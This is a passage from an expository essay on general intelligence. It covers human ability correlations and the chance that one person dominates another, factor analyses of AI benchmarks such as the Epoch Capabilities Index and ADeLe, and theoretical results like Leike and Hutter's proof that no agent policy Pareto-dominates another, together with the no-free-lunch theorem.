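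Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes them. Psychometric g is well established. Tests that researchers built independently to measure seemingly different abilities yield versions of g that correlate above 0.95. Psychological g would explain this agreement, but so would Thomson's account, because two broad sets of tests would draw on most of the same elements. A single cause, overlapping elements and mutual help can all produce the same positive correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which one is responsible.

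### How often one person dominates another

Whatever causes the correlation between abilities, we can calculate how it affects the chance that one of two random people dominates the other. With ten independent abilities and normally distributed scores, that chance is about 0.2%, by the coin-toss calculation. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, it is 2 in 11, or about 18%.

We can derive the second figure by subtracting Y's score from X's on each ability. The ten differences also correlate at 0.5, so we can write each one as G + Sᵢ, where G is common to all ten and Sᵢ is specific to ability i. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, G and the ten specific parts are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. X wins on ability i when Sᵢ is greater than −G, so X wins on all ten exactly when −G is the smallest of the eleven numbers −G, S₁, S₂, …, S₁₀. Since −G has the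 same distribution as the others, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so X's chance is 1/11. Y has the same chance, so the chance that one of them wins on all ten is 2/11. For d abilities it is 2/(d + 1).

For other correlations we need a formula that Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex*, quote from earlier work. If every pair correlates at ρ, the chance that all d differences are positive is the average value of

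Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ)))ᵈ

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(z) is the chance that such a variable falls below z. At ρ = 0.5 the square root is 1, and the average is 1/(d + 1), as before. Working it out numerically for ten abilities gives the following.

| Correlation between every pair of abilities | Chance that one person dominates the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.2% |
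| 0.8 | 46% |

Real correlations are unequal, and no such simple formula exists for them. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) proves a lower bound that covers unequal correlations, but it is loose. For ten abilities with pairwise correlations of 0.5, it guarantees only 1.3% in each direction, while the true value is 9.1%.

A correlation of 0.5 between abilities is realistic for people. With ten abilities, the first principal component then explains 55% of the variance, which is within the range that Krakauer calls typical. A general factor about as strong as the human one therefore raises the chance of dominance roughly ninetyfold, but about 82% of random pairs are still incomparable. Dominance becomes rarer as the number of dimensions grows, and with 80 narrow abilities and the same correlation it would occur in about 2.5% of pairs.

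Dominance is more common between people who are far apart on the common factor. Suppose X is two standard deviations above Y, which is roughly 30 IQ points. Under the same assumptions, X has a 44% chance of being ahead on all ten abilities. At three standard deviations the chance is 84%. So in most pairs 30 points apart, the person who is lower on the common factor would be better at one or more of the ten abilities, even though people often treat a gap of that size as settling who is more intelligent.

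### Change is a different question

These findings concern differences between people at one time. Improvement is a change within one agent, and it can follow a different pattern. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up will probably make more.

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) compared how task scores correlate across people with how they correlate across days for each person. In the study, 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties performed nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days over roughly six months. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the pattern varied from one person to the next. Someone having a good day on one task was not necessarily having a good day on the rest.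 One reason is that some causes of differences between people, such as genes, don't vary within a person.

The abilities of whole populations also change unevenly. The rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century is known as the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented gains of 3 to 5 points per decade. *Looking for Flynn effects in a recent online U.S. adult sample* (Dworak, Revelle and Condon, 2023) reviews this research and notes that the largest gains came in fluid intelligence, on tests such as completing abstract patterns. Gains in acquired knowledge were smaller and may have stopped around 1987. Arthur Jensen pointed out that the gains did not follow the tests' loadings on g, and he doubted that general intelligence had risen. If he was right, g explains little of the change between generations, even though it explains much of the difference between people.

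Scores also do not change in the same direction at every level of ability. *The Flynn effect for fluid IQ may not generalize to all ages* (2019) compares scores from 1989 and 2003 on one test of fluid intelligence, using a sample of 10,073 American adolescents. According to Dworak and colleagues' summary, scores did not rise in the sample as a whole, but they rose by the equivalent of 2.5 IQ points per decade among the most able and fell by 3.5 among the least able.

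Dworak and colleagues analysed answers from 394,378 American adults who took a free online survey between 2006 and 2018. For each age from 18 to 60, they estimated how much scores changed per calendar year, then averaged these estimates across ages. The figures below are in standard deviations per year, so 0.02 corresponds to 3 IQ points per decade.

| Test | Years | Change per year | Change, adjusted for education and gender |
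|---|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns | 2006–2018 | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Letter and number series, 8 questions | 2006–2018 | −0.012 | −0.019 |
| Letter and number series, 9 questions | 2011–2018 | 0.000 | −0.018 |
| Verbal reasoning | 2006–2018 | +0.002 | −0.007 |
| Rotating shapes in three dimensions | 2011–2018 | +0.030 | +0.013 |

Spatial rotation scores rose while some other scores fell, so neither the earlier nor the later participants had an average profile at least as high on every score. The overall score on all 60 questions fell between 2011 and 2018, so that score alone would have hidden the rise in rotation. The contrast is less clear because the rotation test started five years late, and over those later years the series scores were flat before adjustment. After adjustment, they fell while rotation rose.

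The survey tested different volunteers each year, about 65% of them women, so it can't show whether any one person got better or worse. Changes in the averages could also reflect changes in who took part or how hard they tried. In *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (Northwestern University, 2023), Dworak said that people might just be getting worse at taking tests of this kind. But some explanations are less likely because the scores moved in opposite directions. Dworak and colleagues argue that poorer health or nutrition should have lowered every score, including rotation. They suggest that video games may have helped to protect spatial skills, but they did not test this explanation.

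### Training and transfer

Training studies come closest to showing what happens to an agent's other abilities when one improves. If a general ability existed and practice raised it, people who trained on one task should get better at many. On Thomson's account, practice could improve a few elements and help only with tasks that use them. Under mutualism, a gain in one ability should spread to the others, but perhaps slowly, since the effects Kievit and colleagues found in adolescents built up over about a year and a half. A higher score on the trained task fits all three accounts, so researchers also have to test abilities the participants did not practise.

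Training can also change what a test measures. Schmiedek and colleagues' participants took a separate test of reasoning before their 100 days of practice. In one version of the working-memory tasks, the correlation between working memory and reasoning fell from 0.96 before practice to 0.51 afterwards, so a good working-memory score became a much weaker sign that someone reasoned well. The drop was similar in another version, and smaller and not statistically significant in the third. The correlation between the speed tasks and a separate test of speed also fell, from 0.58 to 0.28. Finding out whether training has improved an agent's reasoning therefore requires testing reasoning itself, even if another score predicted it well before training.

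## One general ability or many: evidence from AI benchmarks

Researchers have applied Spearman's approach to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 models and 12 benchmarks in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), and found one factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, more than is typical for human tests. They described it as a factor of achievement, not intelligence, because it resembled crystallized intelligence and they found little sign of fluid intelligence. Newer models also show a strong first factor. Researchers disagree about how much the factor leaves out and why it exists.

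### How much one factor explains

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, programming, mathematics and following instructions. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance. It was also the only factor larger than chance would produce, according to parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real data with those in random data of the same size. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Even the lowest loading means that the benchmark shared 59% of its variance with the factor.

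These loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.75 between benchmarks. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of benchmarks correlates at that level, one of two randomly chosen models will outscore the other on all ten about 40% of the time. The figure for people, with ten abilities correlating at 0.5, was 18%. AI models are therefore easier to rank than people, but in most random pairs, neither model is better on every benchmark.

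Krakauer found an even stronger first component, but in far fewer models. He had only 42% of the possible scores for his 39 models, and only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance. On the same five benchmarks, it explained 92% for seven models from the year to March 2024 and 77% for seven from the following six months. For later models it explained 64%, but that figure comes from only four models and four benchmarks.

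Krakauer attributes the decline to specialisation, which is plausible, but benchmark saturation could also cause it. When most new models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between them, which lowers correlations. Krakauer estimates that one of his core benchmarks levels off at 94%. He found no second factor larger than chance would produce in any period with enough models to test.

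A bigger sample can reveal weaker factors. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. In the structure they preferred, each question draws on one general ability and another specific to its benchmark. On held-out answers, this structure gave a right answer a higher probability of being right than a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a single factor. They call the single-factor view untenable, which seems too strong for a gain of that size. When they shuffled the questions between benchmarks at random, flexible structures could still fit well, so part of the improvement may come from flexibility rather than real abilities.

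But Hardy and colleagues also found that the general and specific factors had different causes. The general factor rose reliably with model size. The factor specific to following instructions depended little on size and heavily on how developers had tuned the model after its main training. The same tuning was associated with lower scores on a factor specific to a test of "soft reasoning". This may reflect a trade-off, but comparing different models can't show that any one of them got worse.

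The number of large factors can also depend on how a researcher scales the scores. Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Parallel analysis suggested five factors, the largest of which accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. When Kearns transformed the same scores to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, two factors of similar size, with 41% and 37%, replaced the dominant one.

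### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, it makes sense to try to put them all on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI does this by combining 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average wouldn't work, because old models were never tested on the new benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI instead works out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others from the scores of models tested on several of them.

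The method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. In its simplest form, a model with capability c has an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty d of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Here is an invented example with a set to 1.

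| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | not tested | 73% | 4 |

We can set the old benchmark's difficulty at 0, since the starting point is arbitrary. P's score on it then implies a capability of 0, and Q's score implies a capability of 2. Q got 27% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark must have a difficulty of 3, and R's 73% on it implies a capability of 4. P and R are now on the same scale, even though they never took the same test. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 5% for P on the new benchmark and 98% for R on the old one. The real index fits all the scores at once, because real scores are never this consistent.

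Because the formula has only one capability number for each model, it assumes that a model with a higher number strictly dominates one with a lower number, doing better on every benchmark, and it treats every exception as error. So a rise in the index can't show that a new model is a Pareto improvement.

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. The individual correlations are less reliable than the medians, because some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

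Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single dimension leaves out, using a principal component analysis of the 39 benchmarks behind an earlier version of the index. The first component explained about half the variance, and all its listed weights were positive and fairly similar. Only one other component was distinguishable from chance, and only barely. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agentic skill, in which a model carries out a task step by step, for example by operating a computer. Its largest negative weights were on two vision tests and one test of very hard mathematics.

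The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, and GPT-5 scored lowest of all. Epoch AI suggests that the pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities, because the company had worked hard on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The negative weights are partly a product of the method, so they don't by themselves show a trade-off. The weights of the second component have to be at right angles to those of the first, so if the first are all positive, some of the second must be negative. Krakauer's analysis has a similar problem. He removed the first component from his five core benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain on one ability at the expense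 of another. But subtracting each model's own average from its five scores would also produce negative correlations. The remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on at least one other. If the remainders vary equally on all five benchmarks, their average correlation is exactly −0.25, even if no trade-off exists.

A better check is to remove only the general improvement over time. When Krakauer did that, all ten correlations were positive. The lowest, between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, was 0.47.

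### One ability, or many that developers raise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

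The correlation between abilities may be contingent, as it is between departments in a hospital. A hospital with good surgeons probably has good radiologists too, because a rich hospital can afford both, but training the surgeons wouldn't improve the radiology department. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that we can measure generality, defined as average performance across tasks, without assuming a hidden ability behind it. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out such an ability.

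The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but couldn't do anything else, whereas early language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. But developers might also buy such data in a deep world if training on one industry's tasks helped with the others.

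One way to tell the worlds apart would be to give models an unusual test that no developer had prepared for. In a deep world, the models that lead on ordinary benchmarks should lead on this one too. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and discovering a sorting rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But for the pattern test with images, the correlation was only 0.09. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49% of the image puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, while people average 81%.

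That only weakly favours the contingent explanation. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models may also have had trouble seeing the patterns rather than reasoning about them, since the best ones matched or beat people when the puzzles consisted of text.

As with people, a training experiment would be more informative. A developer could train a model on only one ability and see which other scores rose. Released models can't provide this evidence because their developers have usually worked on many abilities at once.

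### Release dates, missing scores and the choice of tests

Two unrelated abilities will correlate strongly across models if both improve over time. Suppose each rises by ten points a year, and individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of ten points. The two abilities will correlate at 0.75 across models spread evenly over six years, but only at about 0.08 among models from a single year. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, because one of its measures covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

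Release dates explain only part of the first component. When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the first component still explained 77% of the variance in his 19 models, down from 90%. When Kearns controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values), the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. It is unclear how much of that fall is evidence against a general ability, because if larger models do better by having more of that ability, controlling for size removes some of what researchers are trying to detect.

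Missing scores are another problem. For its component analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap with an average of the scores from the five most similar models. This method is reasonable, but it gives an ordinary score to a model with an unusual weakness on a benchmark it was never tested on. It can therefore make models look more alike in their strengths than they are.

The most serious limitation of factor analysis is that it works only from differences between test-takers. As the ADeLe Team points out, it therefore can't detect an ability that all the models in a sample have or that all of them lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised. In a sample of such models, this ability would never appear as a factor, however important it is. Once one developer built a model that had it, a new dimension would appear in the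 data even if every other model stayed the same.

Researchers have counted different numbers of factors in AI benchmark results. A 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three, Ilić found one and Epoch AI found two. The ADeLe Team thinks this is partly because the models changed between studies and each study covered a modest range of tests. Epoch AI's benchmarks, for instance, mostly tested reasoning and mathematics. Both problems are smaller in human testing, because human abilities change slowly and psychologists have spent decades broadening their tests.

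The choice of tests can also raise correlations. The ADeLe Team examined 14 benchmarks and found that most required abilities their designers hadn't mentioned. If a mathematics benchmark and a law exam both depend on careful reading, their scores will correlate because the tests share elements, as Thomson explained in 1916. Unlike Epoch AI's two explanations, this third one requires neither a general ability nor developers who improve everything at once.

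### Adding people to the scale

A single scale of ability fails badly when it includes people as well as models. The average person solves nearly all the puzzles in the early versions of ARC-AGI but does little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, and a single capability score cannot rank the person above such a model on one benchmark and below it on the other.

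In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the index that deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability in the formula, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

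| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles | probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | chemistry, biology and physics questions | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | long tasks on a computer | about level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | older reading and fact tests | unknown, because the newest models never took them |

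These results predate GPT-6 Astra. The four-ability version predicted held-back scores far better than the one-ability version, so the extra dimensions capture something real. This doesn't show that there are exactly four abilities, or that these are the right ones. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and with so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

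To get a single answer, the researchers had to make two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and they biased the estimates towards each new model in a family improving on the one before. The data could override this bias, but it had a strong influence where data were sparse. An apparent improvement on all four abilities from one version to the next may therefore be partly a result of the bias. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

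### Abilities defined in advance

Another approach is to choose the abilities before looking at any scores. ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) has 18 scales, which cover reasoning, attention, several kinds of knowledge and other demands. For each scale, experts wrote a guide for rating how much of the ability a question requires. After rating thousands of questions, the ADeLe team could plot how often each model succeeded at each level of demand. The resulting profile shows, for example, how difficult the reasoning in a question can get before a model starts to fail.

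An ADeLe level depends on the written guide, so it doesn't change when new models or benchmarks are added. In the Epoch index, such additions can shift the scale for every model. ADeLe can also show that every model lacks an ability, which factor analysis cannot.

The profiles help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. The team tested 15 models on kinds of task it had not used to build their profiles. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success about 80% of the time on average, and between 73% and 85% of the time for individual models. Guessing would give 50%. These are the team's own figures, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from early 2025 or earlier.

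ADeLe's scales differ in meaning, but this doesn't establish that AI has 18 separate abilities, because two abilities with different definitions can still rise and fall together in every model. The ADeLe team says the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers check which ones improve prediction. An advantage of such a list for judging improvement is that it exists before the new model does.

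### Will the next model be a Pareto improvement?

As with people, dominance is likely only when one model is far ahead of the other on the common factor. Suppose that ten benchmarks each share 75% of their variance with a common factor, roughly as Haznitrama and colleagues found, and that the remaining 25% is independent and normally distributed. If the new model is g standard deviations above the old one on the factor, its chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark is Φ(g√1.5), where Φ is defined as in the formula for people. Its chance of scoring higher on all ten is that probability raised to the tenth power.

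| Lead on the common factor | Benchmarks on which the new model is worse, on average | Chance that it is ahead on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 2.7 | 4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.1 | 31% |
| 2 standard deviations | fewer than 0.1 | 93% |

The standard deviation here is calculated across the whole sample of models, weak and strong. A model from several years ago may be two standard deviations behind a current one, in which case the current one is probably better at everything on the list. Consecutive releases are usually much closer together, so individual updates often lower a few scores even though AI can appear to improve steadily on every benchmark over the years.

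The table probably understates the chance that an update within one family is ahead on all ten, because successive versions tend to share strengths and weaknesses, as the cluster of Claude models suggests. If the independent parts of the two versions' scores correlate at 0.5, that chance rises to 12% for the smallest lead and 65% for the middle one. Some of the apparent losses would also be measurement error.

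The cause of the factor also matters, and the table can't reflect it. If one underlying ability drives most scores, a developer who raises it should also improve abilities that nobody worked on. If developers have been raising many abilities separately, the pattern will last only as long as they keep funding work on all of them. A company that spent its whole budget on coding could then produce a model that was better at coding but no better at anything else, or even worse at some things, although every earlier model in the data had improved in every area.

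## Why no agent can improve in every possible environment

On ten benchmarks, one AI model can dominate another if it is far enough ahead. But ten benchmarks are a small sample of what an agent might have to do, and the working definition of intelligence refers to "a wide range of environments". Under the strictest reading of "better at everything", every environment that a computer program could simulate is a separate dimension. No agent then dominates any other, and no change in an agent's behaviour that affects its rewards is a Pareto improvement.

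### Policies, values and AIXI

For the proof, an agent is its policy, a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. A history is the sequence of the agent's past actions and observations, including its rewards. Two agents with the same policy behave identically in every environment, even if they are built differently.

The agent's score in an environment is its value, the total reward it can expect there. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite even if the agent runs forever. For example, the first reward might have a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step then has a value of 1, and one that gets 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards has a value of 1/2. If V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν, the agent's profile is the infinite list of V(π,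 ν) for every computable ν. The definition of dominance stays the same.

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, in 2000. Its environment is unknown, so it gives each computable environment a positive weight w(ν), with larger weights for environments that a short program can simulate. It then follows the policy with the highest weighted total, Σ w(ν)V(π, ν). No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers have used it as a standard for what an agent with unlimited computing power could do.

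Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that an agent of this kind is Pareto optimal. To see why, suppose another policy did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one, say by 0.1 in an environment with a weight of 0.02. Its weighted total would be at least 0.002 higher than AIXI's. But AIXI has the highest possible weighted total by definition, so no such policy exists. The same reasoning works for any positive weights and any collection of environments. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be optimal.

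### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, not only AIXI (Theorem 18). This includes an agent that presses the same button forever.

A machine with two buttons shows why. Suppose the old version of an agent presses left first and the new version presses right first. Here is the value each version achieves on two possible machines.

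| Machine | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 forever if the first press is left, otherwise 0 forever | 1 | 0 |
| Pays 1 forever if the first press is right, otherwise 0 forever | 0 | 1 |

Each version beats the other on one machine, so they are incomparable. This is true however much cleverer the new version is, because the two machines look the same until the first press and the agent has no way to observe or calculate beforehand which one it faces.

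The general proof finds the equivalent of that first press for any two policies.

1. Suppose a new policy dominates an old one. It must have a higher value in at least one environment, so after some history that both could reach, the two policies choose different actions while there are still rewards to gain.
2. Take the first such history and build an environment that replays its observations and rewards. Both policies behave identically up to this point and collect the same rewards.
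3. At the next step, the environment responds to the old policy's choice with a reward of 1 forever, and to any other action with a reward of 0 forever.
4. The old policy now has a higher value than the new one in this environment, so the new policy doesn't dominate it after all.

A program can simulate this environment by storing only a finite list of observations and rewards and one action, so the environment is computable even if the old policy isn't. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because they give a policy more reward than its rivals.

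The old policy's lead can be very small, but any lead is enough to prevent dominance. If the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the policies first differ at the fourth step, the lead is 1/16 + 1/32 + …, or 1/8. If they first differ at step 21, it is about one in a million.

Swapping the two rewards produces an environment in which the new policy has the higher value. Any two policies therefore either have the same value in every environment or are incomparable. For example, fixing a bug that made a chess program give away its queen in a certain position is not a Pareto improvement, because some environment matches chess up to that position and then yields a reward of 1 forever if the program gives away its queen. An update that changes no action, such as tidying the code, leaves the profile unchanged, so it is not an improvement either.

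The argument also applies to agents that choose partly at random. If the old version presses left first 60% of the time and the new version 50%, their values on the first machine in the table are 0.6 and 0.5.

Excluding very complicated environments would not restore dominance, because the proof needs only environments with a finite number of internal states, as Leike and Hutter remark. The two-button machines have three states each: waiting, giving reward and giving no reward. One-way choices also exist in ordinary life, for example when a hungry walker has to pick between two unfamiliar mushrooms. The list of environments is unrealistic because it includes both versions of every choice. For each environment in which looking before crossing the road helps the agent, there is another in which looking ruins it, and both count equally in a test of dominance.

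### The no-free-lunch theorem

People often support similar conclusions with the no-free-lunch theorem, which is a different result. Wolpert and Macready published it for search problems in 1997. A search algorithm looks for good values of an unknown function by evaluating one point at a time, like a prospector drilling test holes. The theorem has four assumptions:

- There is a finite number of points and of possible values.
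- The algorithm never evaluates the same point twice.
- Its performance depends only on the values it has found.
- Every possible function counts equally in the average.

Under these assumptions, all search algorithms have the same average performance.

Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty or holding one coin, and a player may open two. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. Ann always opens boxes 1 and 2. Ben opens box 1, then opens box 2 if he found a coin and box 3 if he didn't. Ann does better when the only coin is in box 2, and Ben does better when the only coin is in box 3. In the other six cases they find the same number. Over all eight cases, each finds one coin on average.

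The theorem concerns that average and allows large differences on individual problems. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) makes this point about an experiment in which 24 orders for evaluating points all had the same mean efficiency, as the theorem predicts.

If every algorithm has the same average, none can dominate another, since dominance implies a higher average. But two algorithms can have different averages without either dominating the other. Suppose that 90% of two-button machines pay for pressing left and 10% for pressing right. The old version then averages 0.9 and the new version 0.1, but neither dominates the other. Theorem 18 therefore allows one agent to be far better than another on average. The no-free-lunch theorem rules that out, but only when all problems count equally. That condition can't hold for the full list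 of computable environments, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity.

The theorem holds only under special conditions. According to a sharper version in Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed in this sense if shuffling a function's values among the points always produces another function in the set. For example, the possible ways to hide a coin in exactly one of several boxes form a closed set, because moving the coin to another box gives another case in the set. If the coin is always in box 1, the set is not closed, and a player who knows this can find the coin every time.

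Closed sets are rare. The eight ways of filling three boxes can form 255 different non-empty sets, and only 15 of them are closed. With ten boxes, the share is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Counting sets doesn't show which ones describe the real world, but *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives separate arguments that important practical problems are unlikely to form closed sets. For example, nearby places usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights of a real landscape would produce terrain that doesn't exist in the real world. Someone looking for a summit can therefore do better than chance by walking uphill.

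The theorem's practical lesson is that an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it meets. Across all functions, when each win and loss is weighted by its size, an algorithm that walks downhill to find low points does no better than one that walks uphill. The theorem weights all problems equally, but Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that this is only a mathematical tool and shouldn't be taken as evidence that all problems are equally likely. Wolpert adds that knowing some problems are more common than others doesn't justify a particular algorithm unless we also have reason to think it handles the common ones well.

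### Leaving out some environments

Theorem 18 applies to any list of environments that includes a suitable buddy environment for every policy. With a shorter list, one agent can again dominate another. Suppose the only environments are two-button machines on which each button always gives the same reward, either 1 or 0, and each agent gets ten presses. One agent alternates between the buttons. Two others each try one button, keep pressing it if it gives 1, and otherwise switch permanently to the other.

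| Machine | Alternates, starting left | Tries left first | Tries right first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons pay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only left pays | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Only right pays | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Neither pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the agents that learn from experience dominate the one that alternates, which matches the ordinary idea that learning improves an agent. But this result depends on leaving out other machines. On a machine that gave a reward of 1 for each change of button, the alternating agent would get 9 and the agent that tries left first would get 1. Anyone who claims dominance on the short list therefore has to justify excluding that machine, perhaps by arguing that machines like it are rare where the agent will work.

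A common restriction is to exclude environments with traps, which are mistakes from which an agent can never recover. None of the four machines in the table contains a trap, since a wrong first press costs one coin and the agent can then change buttons. Excluding traps isn't enough to rank every pair of agents. The two learning agents are still incomparable because each loses a coin when its first guess is wrong.

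That difference disappears if we compare only long-run results. After a million presses, a learning agent's average reward is at most a millionth below the best possible on every machine in the table, whichever button it tried first. The alternating agent's average stays at one half when only one button gives a reward. So in the long run, the two learning agents tie and both dominate the alternating one.

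Hutter calls a policy "self-optimizing" if its average reward approaches the best possible in every environment on the list. He proved that if any policy does this, the one with the highest weighted total does too. Such policies exist, for example, for ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can see its environment's current state and will eventually revisit every state whatever it does. Ordinary life isn't like that, since a driver can't learn from a fatal crash. A list that excludes environments with such traps leaves out the situations in which caution matters most.

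When the environments include traps, long-run averages don't help, because an agent that presses the wrong button on a one-chance machine gets 0 forever. Researchers have therefore tried comparing the reward an agent can expect from its current position with the most it could still get from there. For BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed to explore more than AIXI does, the average gap between the two shrinks to zero in every computable environment. AIXI fails to achieve this in some environments because it stops exploring too early. If we score agents by this long-run gap alone, BayesExp dominates AIXI, even though the two are incomparable on total reward.

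Under this scoring, an agent that makes the wrong press on a one-chance machine then gets a perfect score, because every later action earns 0 and it can do no better. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can pass the test by walking into traps. They also note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Long-run comparisons can restore dominance over all computable environments, but only by ignoring losses that most people would care about.

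### Averaging within broad abilities

Most practical tests instead group environments into broad abilities, such as mathematics or memory, and average the scores within each group. Gains can then offset losses within a group, so the buddy environments no longer prevent dominance.

The averages need weights, though, and the weights can change the result. Here are two invented agents, tested on two language tasks and two math tasks.

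| Agent | Essays | Translation | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Y | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

If essays and translation count equally towards the language score, X averages 60 for language and 70 for mathematics, while Y averages 65 and 60, so the two agents are incomparable. If essays make up three quarters of the language score, X gets 70 on both abilities and Y gets 62.5 and 60, so X dominates. The difference comes entirely from how the two tasks are weighted within the language score, since neither agent has changed and language is never compared with mathematics.

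In general, an agent's score on an ability is Σ w(ν)V(π, ν), summed over the environments in that group. AIXI maximizes the same kind of weighted total, but over a larger set of environments. The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4 on ten abilities therefore did not require weighing mathematics against memory, but it still depended on how much each kind of question counted within an ability.

A tester could try to avoid this by accepting an update only if it raised the averages under every possible choice of weights. Such an update couldn't lower the score in any single environment, because some choice of weights would put nearly all the weight on that environment. The test would therefore require dominance over the separate environments, which Theorem 18 rules out for the full list.

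Some weights are easier to defend than others. An employer might sample tasks from a year of office work, so that each kind of task counts as often as it comes up. Dominance on the resulting scores would be useful to know about, but it would not mean improvement on every task. With infinitely many environments, some such choice is unavoidable, because weights that add up to 1 must put nearly all of their total on a finite number of environments, leaving very little for the rest.

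### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

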